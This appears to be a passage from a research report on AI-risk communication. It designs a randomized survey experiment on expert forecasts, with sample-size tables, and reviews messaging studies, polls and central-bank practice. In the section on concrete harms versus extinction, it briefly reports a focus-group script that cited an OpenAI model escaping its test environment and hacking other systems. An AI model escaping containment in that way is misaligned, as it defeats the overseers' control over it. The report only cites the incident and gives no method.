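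A researcher could copy this procedure for AI almost step by step, but the results would support fewer conclusions.

### What carries over and what doesn't

The economic forecasting panel's average probability of a fall in output in the following quarter has predicted past recessions well. AI experts have no comparable record on the largest questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody can have a track record of predicting AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and that experts' answers change substantially with how the question is framed.

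Disagreement among experts helps the experiment, because an active control needs two truthful figures that are far apart. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. But the researcher can no longer call a change of belief a correction, because nobody knows which experts are right.

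Inflation also has a standard unit, percent per year, while AI outcomes need a definition first. To ask a question about general intelligence that could be settled, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would one day agree that general intelligence existed. Learning rates still make sense for AI if the forecast and the belief question use the same definition and deadline. The forecast that AI could replace 14% or 47% of jobs had no deadline, so the small changes in one-year beliefs were hard to interpret.

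Statistics offices publish inflation every month, so researchers can soon check whose expectations were right. They can't check forecasts of catastrophe this way, but they can ask a related question that will be answered soon. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts in biosecurity and virology to predict the result of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models. The participants also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028.

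The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete the core tasks, but 5% did. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and gave new estimates of the outbreak risk. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also saw each other's predictions, and there was no control group, so the trial result may not have caused all of the change. Still, a result that greatly surprises forecasters can change their estimate of disaster only a little.

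Haaland and colleagues recommend asking people how sure they are of their answers, partly because this separates those who hold a strong mistaken belief from those who don't know. The question is close to essential for AI risk, because people who shop every week have some basis for an answer about inflation but may have none for an answer about extinction. If they put the chance of extinction at 20%, that could be a firm opinion or a guess.

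The hardest difference from inflation to design around is how fast AI changes. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* revisits a forecast that was only a month old. The forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours, up from five hours at the time of the forecast.

Rapid AI progress doesn't bias a randomized comparison, because all the groups experience it. But it means that researchers should collect expert forecasts shortly before the survey, and that a learning rate estimated in one year may not hold in the next.

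### One experiment in full

Suppose the survey begins in February 2027. Participants answer two questions in percent:

- **Near-term question:** What is the chance that the best AI score on a named test will reach a stated level by December 31, 2027?
- **Catastrophe question:** What is the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment by 2100?

A count of serious AI incidents would mean more to most people than a benchmark score. But the count would depend on who reports incidents and who decides which are serious, and participants could reasonably disagree about both. If the researchers use a benchmark, AI could reach the chosen level as early as March, so they should choose that level as late as possible. Revenue is a possible substitute because it has no maximum. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* collects predictions of both benchmark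 scores and revenue, and reports that forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks in 2025 but underestimated revenue growth.

In January, the researchers put both questions to a panel of AI experts and, for each question, choose two forecasts that are 20 percentage points apart. They publish their selection rule beforehand, such as taking the pair closest to the panel's median. Forecasts that far apart should exist, since the concerned experts and the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration ended about 20 points apart on the probability of catastrophe.

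Each participant first answers both questions and says how sure they are of each answer. They then see the higher forecast, the lower forecast or neither, chosen at random for each question separately. Both forecasts have the same source description, as in the recession experiment, so that neither looks more credible.

Because the draws are independent, the researchers can use the same people to study both questions. They can compare how far people follow experts on a question that will soon have an answer and on one that won't. They can also test whether a higher forecast of test scores raises people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. But only a ninth of the sample sees no forecast at all, so comparisons with that group will be imprecise.

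Participants then answer questions about worry and policy before giving both probabilities and their confidence again. Measuring confidence twice is useful because a forecast should make people more confident as well as change their estimates, as it did in a later experiment by Roth and Wohlfart. At the end, participants restate their catastrophe estimate as "1 in X", since the format can greatly change the answer.

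Follow-up surveys after 2, 8 and 26 weeks repeat the questions without the forecasts. The two-week survey allows a comparison with the recession experiment. Eight weeks is about the longest that most economists wait to follow up, and 26 weeks is closer to the time it takes to pass a law or run an election campaign. All three surveys come before the near-term question closes, so participants can't look up the result unless AI reaches the level early.

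The near-term question allows one more test. In the first survey, participants also say what their catastrophe estimate would be if AI reached the level and if it didn't. In January 2028, the researchers tell everyone what happened and ask for their catastrophe estimate again. If someone expected to become much more worried but didn't, they either misjudged how they would react or learned something reassuring in the meantime.

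### How many people it needs

If people have a learning rate of 0.2, forecasts 20 points apart should leave the two groups 4 points apart. The number of people needed to detect this is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / effect²

SD is the standard deviation of the answers. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With an SD of 25 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 16, or 613 people per group and 1,839 in all.

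The standard deviation is a guess that falls between the values from two kinds of evidence. After people read the recession forecasts, their answers had a standard deviation of 17 points in one group and 22 in the other. Opinions about AI can vary much more. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 265 AI researchers estimated the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2100, and their answers had a standard deviation of 34 points.

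Follow-ups need far larger samples, because the effect has shrunk by then. If 30% of the 4 points remains, the researchers need to detect a difference of 1.2 points. Even 30% may be optimistic for a 26-week wave, since only about 40% of the effect of the recession forecasts remained after two weeks.

Knowing people's priors reduces the sample size needed, because researchers can subtract the part of each later answer that the prior predicts. This multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between priors and later answers. When r is 0.7, the study needs about half as many people.

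| Situation | Effect, in points | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the forecasts | 4 | 613 |
| The same, with a standard deviation of 34.5 | 4 | About 1,170 |
| The same, with a learning rate of 0.1 | 2 | 2,450 |
| Follow-up, if 30% of the effect remains | 1.2 | About 6,800 |
| The same, with priors correlated 0.7 with answers | 1.2 | About 3,500 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.5 | 1.2 | About 5,100 |
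| The same, with a correlation of 0.25 | 1.2 | About 6,400 |

*Except where stated, the standard deviation is 25 and the calculation ignores priors.*

The lower correlations look more realistic. In the recession experiment, among people who saw the same forecast, those with priors 10 points higher gave answers about 4 points higher, which implies a correlation near 0.5. Two weeks later, the gap was only 2 points, which implies a correlation of perhaps 0.25. At that correlation, measuring priors would barely reduce the sample size needed.

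These figures count only people who complete the follow-up. Roth and Wohlfart reached 65% of their participants again after two weeks. If half of the participants still answer after 26 weeks, getting 6,400 completed surveys per group would require recruiting more than 38,000 people in total.

Even that sample would be too small to reliably measure how a lasting change in belief affects support for a policy. In an experiment with exactly 80% power, the expected estimate is 2.8 standard errors from zero. That corresponds to an F-statistic of about 8 (2.8²), below the usual minimum of 10. Roth and Wohlfart had this problem in their follow-up, where the F-statistic was 6.4, and reported only the differences between groups.

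Running the 26-week wave on the original 613 people per group would waste money. With half of them gone, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least 5.7 points, which is larger than the effect on the first day. A team with a few thousand participants should concentrate on the two-week wave or use forecasts that are further apart. Doubling the gap between forecasts to 40 points would cut every number in the table to a quarter if the learning rate stayed the same, but participants might find such extreme forecasts less credible.

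A study of officials needs a smaller design because there are few of them. Three groups of 613 would take about a quarter of all US state legislators. With 300 officials, the researchers should drop the group that sees nothing and put 150 in each of the other two. They could then detect a difference of about 8 points, which would require a learning rate of 0.4. Vivalt and Coville's results suggest that officials may respond more strongly than experts do, but a null result from 300 people would be only weak evidence that the information has no effect.

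### Choosing which truth to show

Researchers who avoid deception can still mislead people by choosing which true statement to show them. The 35% recession forecast came from the most pessimistic of 31 forecasters, whose median forecast was 15%. Participants learned that the 35% figure came from a financial services provider that regularly took part in the survey, and they could easily have taken it for a typical view.

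In that case, the selection did little harm to beliefs on average. Participants started at 41%, and the pessimistic group ended at 34% and the optimistic group at 24%, so even the pessimistic forecast brought people closer to the professionals. But someone who started at 15% and read 35% had reason to move away from them. The forecasts also seem to have affected people's investments. By the follow-up, 54 people in the optimistic group reported buying more stocks than they sold, compared with 41 in the pessimistic group.

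The obvious remedy, telling participants that experts disagree and that they will see only one forecast, conflicts with the method. Roth and Wohlfart explain that their design works only if participants don't fully correct for how the forecast was chosen, because people who worked out the average forecast would all reach the same estimate. Warnings can also lower trust. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment in which people reminded of a government's inconsistency during the pandemic revised their beliefs less and trusted the government less.

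Researchers often keep some details of a study secret until it ends. Fossett (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, registered an experiment on beliefs about AI progress but withheld the abstract because participants might otherwise learn about the design.

A reasonable compromise for AI risk is to say on the consent form that different participants will see different forecasts by real experts, without saying how far apart the forecasts are. This will probably lower the learning rate somewhat, but it will also bring it closer to the rate outside a survey, where people know that experts disagree. Choosing forecasts near the panel's median instead of its extremes also helps, though it limits the gap between forecasts that makes the experiment affordable.

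Debriefing is harder to arrange. Participants should eventually see the full range of forecasts, the median, and why they were shown a particular one. If they see this at the end of the first survey, every group has the same information and the follow-ups can't measure persistence. If they see it after 26 weeks, some people will have spent half a year with an unusually alarming or reassuring number, and those who dropped out may never open the message. The researchers could debrief a random half right after the first survey and the rest at 26 weeks. This would also test whether debriefing works, but it would halve the sample for measuring persistence.

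Officials should get the full range on the first day, because a legislator might vote on an AI bill before the second survey. A persistence estimate from 150 people per group would be too imprecise to justify that risk.

The researchers also need a rule for forecasts that become outdated during the study. If someone read in February that AI had a 30% chance of reaching a certain score, and AI reaches it in April, the researchers should tell them, even if that ends the near-term part of the study four months early.

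## What the experiments imply for risk communication

Whether a message about AI risk succeeds depends on its purpose. A message meant to inform succeeds if it makes people's beliefs more accurate, which can include calming someone who was too worried. The same message has probably failed if it was meant to mobilize people to do something, such as sign a petition or call a legislator.

Political advertising shows how far a message's persuasiveness can diverge from its accuracy. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines survey experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos. Populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One script includes the claim that within five years "AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs", with no source for the projection. The workers that Aoki and colleagues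 surveyed in 2024 had a median five-year forecast of 20%. The test measured only support for the party, so it made no difference whether 75% was a reasonable figure.

Measuring whether people are better informed is harder. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment on warnings about using chatbots for health questions. The experiment measured people's trust in language models, their preference between AI and an existing alternative, and their confidence in judging when to rely on AI, but people can be confident and wrong. Their own ratings of how informed they are are no more reliable. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who read a paragraph about AI and the environment rated themselves 4 to 5 points less informed, on a 100-point scale, than people who read nothing. They may have learned that the subject was more complicated than they thought.

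Although nobody can compare beliefs about catastrophe with the truth, a communicator who wants to inform people can check whether they remember a forecast, know what conditions it assumed, and know that other experts disagree with it.

### The Seismic Foundation's ranking

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would move people to act. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. In October 2025 the team showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make them most likely to act. Messages about jobs did best, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last.

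The team used best–worst choices, also called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times would score 0.14. People tend to rate everything highly, and forcing them to choose prevents this, so the method is good at separating messages that would get similar ratings on a scale.

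However, the scores are only relative. Participants pick one best and one worst message in every question, so some message has to come last even if all 18 would move people to act. Suppose a message about jobs would get 6% of readers to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 5%. If participants can sense the difference, they will pick the jobs message over the extinction one, just as they would if the figures were 30% and 1%.

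The method also doesn't measure what people come to believe. There was no control group, and nobody estimated a probability before and after reading. Participants predicted what would motivate them, and such predictions can be poor. In the political speech experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed it. The team's own focus groups raise a similar doubt about the winning theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

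Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One line, about AI being a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the average for the mental health theme, which was about zero without it. Different sentences about extinction might have done better or worse.

Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the results are less uniform than the abstract's statement that it performed lowest "across all demographics". Weapons of mass destruction outscored both inequality and mental health, which shows that near harms did not always beat distant catastrophes. People may find a catastrophe easier to take seriously when they recognize the weapon. In the September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about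 AI agents doing so on their own.

Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilize the public. They consider extinction a real risk and hope that anger about jobs and chatbots will produce laws that also reduce that risk. The ranking is a sensible first screening of slogans for that purpose, but a government agency can't use it to learn which message leaves people better informed.

### Concrete harms or extinction

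The argument for leading with concrete harms is that people engage with dangers they can connect to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues add that reminders of death make people defensive and that most people underestimate exponential growth, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the well-publicized extinction statement of 2023 and that year's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, then rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. But searches follow the news, and the team warns that search data are volatile.

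Campaigns that lead with jobs and children might also produce the wrong laws. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would help against many dangers. They concede that campaigns could get no further than age limits for chatbots. A worker worried about losing a job has good reason to want retraining money, but that does nothing to keep AI under human control.

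People who favor stating the risk of extinction plainly argue first that it is more honest, since someone who thinks extinction is the main danger but talks only about jobs is withholding their real reason for concern. Experiments offer some support for this approach. The headlines tested by Hoes and Gilardi made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, with no consistent sign that they distracted people from present harms. The risk of extinction can also feel personal. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who read the warnings on her way home from dropping her children at school and stopped in her tracks. One anecdote proves little, but it suggests that a message about existential risk can also be about children.

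One objection is that belief doesn't produce action. In the June poll Jain presented, most voters who thought extinction likely still didn't rank AI among their top two issues. This is a serious problem for a campaign, but less so for anyone whose aim is to inform. Trippenbach and colleagues go further and argue that years of warnings haven't mobilized the public, citing polls in which about 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. Since their paper came out a year ago, Quinnipiac has found 73% concerned about human survival, and 77% wanting companies to slow the development of powerful AI or stop it until its safety can be evaluated. The questions differ, so these figures don't establish that concern has risen, and no poll can show that the warnings caused a rise.

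Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that messages about present problems and future catastrophes can work together. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants reacted to scripts that began with present problems, moved on to future catastrophes and ended with proposed laws. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for those laws may therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause human extinction.

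The first script failed to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious added the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident. It was both a present event and a sign of a larger danger, so a message about it can be concrete and existential at once. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an argument about AI making people dumber, and had no control group. The story needs a randomized test before anyone relies on the result.

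### What central banks learned

Central banks have been trying to explain uncertain forecasts to the public for longer than anyone in AI, and their experience largely supports short messages. In the 2018 American experiment, the Federal Reserve's forecast alone worked about as well as its full statement, but newspaper articles written for ordinary readers did worse. Plain writing doesn't help much if it leaves out the figure that matters or comes from a source that readers discount.

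To reach several audiences, the Bank of England has published its quarterly inflation report since 2017 with a short illustrated summary in everyday language above the technical document. In *Enhancing Central Bank Communications with Simple and Relatable Information* (2019), David Bholat and colleagues found that the summary improved the public's understanding, and that relating the content to people's lives improved it further. An AI company or safety institute could easily use a similar format, with one sentence that is true on its own, then a page with the conditions and the range of expert opinion, and then the full evaluation.

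Field evidence is less encouraging about whether messages reach people. The public barely noticed the Federal Reserve's announcement of a new strategy, and a carefully tested message about AI won't help if people don't see it.

Repeating a message helps it reach more people and helps them remember it. The Bank of Italy's quarterly figures kept affecting firms' expectations while inflation was low. A central bank can repeat a 2% inflation target for decades, but a forecast about AI's abilities may be out of date within a few months, so a communicator who repeats it has to keep updating it. Standing advice, such as which independent body to consult, is easier to repeat.

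### A number or a story

The evidence on how people respond to numbers about AI risk is modest. Workers barely responded to an undated, unsourced forecast of job losses, while German tax advisers responded much more to specific official figures. A communicator who uses a number should therefore say exactly what it measures, what date it applies to, and who estimated it. Randomized evidence on numbers about catastrophe seems to be lacking, and a low expert estimate may reassure people whose own estimates were higher.

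Stories are easier to remember, and the focus groups suggest that a real incident can make an abstract danger believable. But when Schiff and Schiff emailed state legislators, stories did not clearly get more attention than expert information.

A vivid story also distorts people's sense of how common something is. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this effect, then recommend stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". That advice makes sense for mobilizing people but is bad for informing them. Giving the frequency alongside the story seems an obvious compromise, borrowed from health communication, where doctors describe a side effect and then say how many patients get it.

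### Showing the other side

The main evidence on counterarguments in the AI case comes from a small poll by AI Impacts. Arguments shown with counterarguments, but without replies to them, tended to lower people's estimates of the risk.

In Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of studies on advertising, politics and other subjects, messages that raised and answered objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that only mentioned objections were less persuasive. This suggests that someone campaigning about AI risk should answer the main objections when good answers exist. Someone trying to inform people should include objections even when they lower the audience's concern, because people who have heard only one side can't judge how strong the case is.

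### Who delivers the message

Direct evidence from research on AI suggests that the messenger has only a small effect. In the experiment on AI and the environment, citing scientists instead of journalists significantly changed only one of many outcomes, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI, and one such result could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues note that an earlier study of home heating choices also found that the content of a message mattered and the messenger didn't.

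But these messengers were both generic and had little at stake, unlike the leaders of AI companies, whom most Americans don't trust. In Engagious' first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second round replaced those warnings with the hacking story, so it can't show whether the same warnings would have been more convincing from someone more trusted.

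Some safety groups are trying to reach audiences through people they already follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on covering rogue AI. A randomized experiment on central banking by Francesco D'Acunto, Andreas Fuster and Michael Weber offers some support for choosing messengers who resemble the audience. Drawing attention to female and Black members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee brought the unemployment expectations of women and Black participants closer to the committee's forecasts. White men did not react against it. It is unknown whether video creators would have a similar influence on beliefs about extinction.

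### Stating uncertainty

Headlines can omit the conditions attached to a risk estimate. According to Maxwell (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September 2026 that current risks were low but that there was a 10% chance of AI killing everyone in the future without proper safeguards. Maxwell's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, and CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, both omitted the condition about safeguards.

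The condition can change the number a great deal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that proper safeguards will be in place, and that they would remove nearly all of the danger. The overall risk is then:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0% = 5%

A reader who saw only the headline would come away with a figure twice as high. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI researchers backed an extinction warning that week and that the Pentagon rejected it. Readers who heard only the researchers or only the Pentagon also missed that disagreement.

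Experiments on how to express uncertainty about AI catastrophe are lacking, so the advice comes from research on other subjects. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested statements of uncertainty about subjects such as unemployment and migration. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, if at all, while saying vaguely that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. This favors "experts' estimates range from under 1% to over 20%" over "experts are unsure". But people may react differently to a range for catastrophe, because it reflects disagreement about how the world works, while a range for unemployment reflects a small measurement error.

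Candor is riskier for campaigners, because the balanced political statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment made people less willing to sign a petition.

### When a warning or a reassurance proves wrong

Failed predictions reduce trust in a communicator, by an amount that depends on the kind of prediction. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that 80% of a reliable forecaster's confident predictions come true, compared with 20% of an unreliable one's. After one failed confident prediction, the listener should, by Bayes' rule, lower the probability that the forecaster is reliable from 50% to 20%.

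If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and nothing happens, a listener who began with 50% confidence in the forecaster should still have about 47%. The chance of no catastrophe was 90% if the forecast was right, and 100% if the true risk was zero, so the outcome is only weak evidence against the forecaster. A warning with a modest probability should therefore cost its source little credibility if a decade passes without catastrophe, while a claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years could ruin its source's reputation by 2031 if it proves wrong.

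People may not reason this way, especially if a headline has turned a 10% chance into a prediction. Evidence from weather warnings suggests that false alarms can do harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false alarms, presumably because residents had learned to ignore warnings. Tornado warnings are frequent enough for people to learn from them. People can't learn the same way from warnings of AI catastrophe, but they may generalize from failed predictions about jobs or elections.

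Wrong reassurance can be worse, because people who trusted it took no precautions. During the mad cow disease epidemic, British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his young daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. In 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. The official inquiry later concluded that the reassurance campaign had been a mistake and that the public felt betrayed. In a milder case, Federal Reserve officials described rising prices as "transitory" in 2021, and inflation passed 9% the following summer.

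Many Americans already distrust reassurance about AI. Blue Rose Research found that 67% distrust leaders in government and technology who say AI will not cause widespread job losses, while 26% trust them. An official with good evidence that a system is safe would do better to describe the tests, say which dangers they didn't cover, and say what result would change that conclusion. If that result later appears, the official can issue a warning without having to take back a promise.
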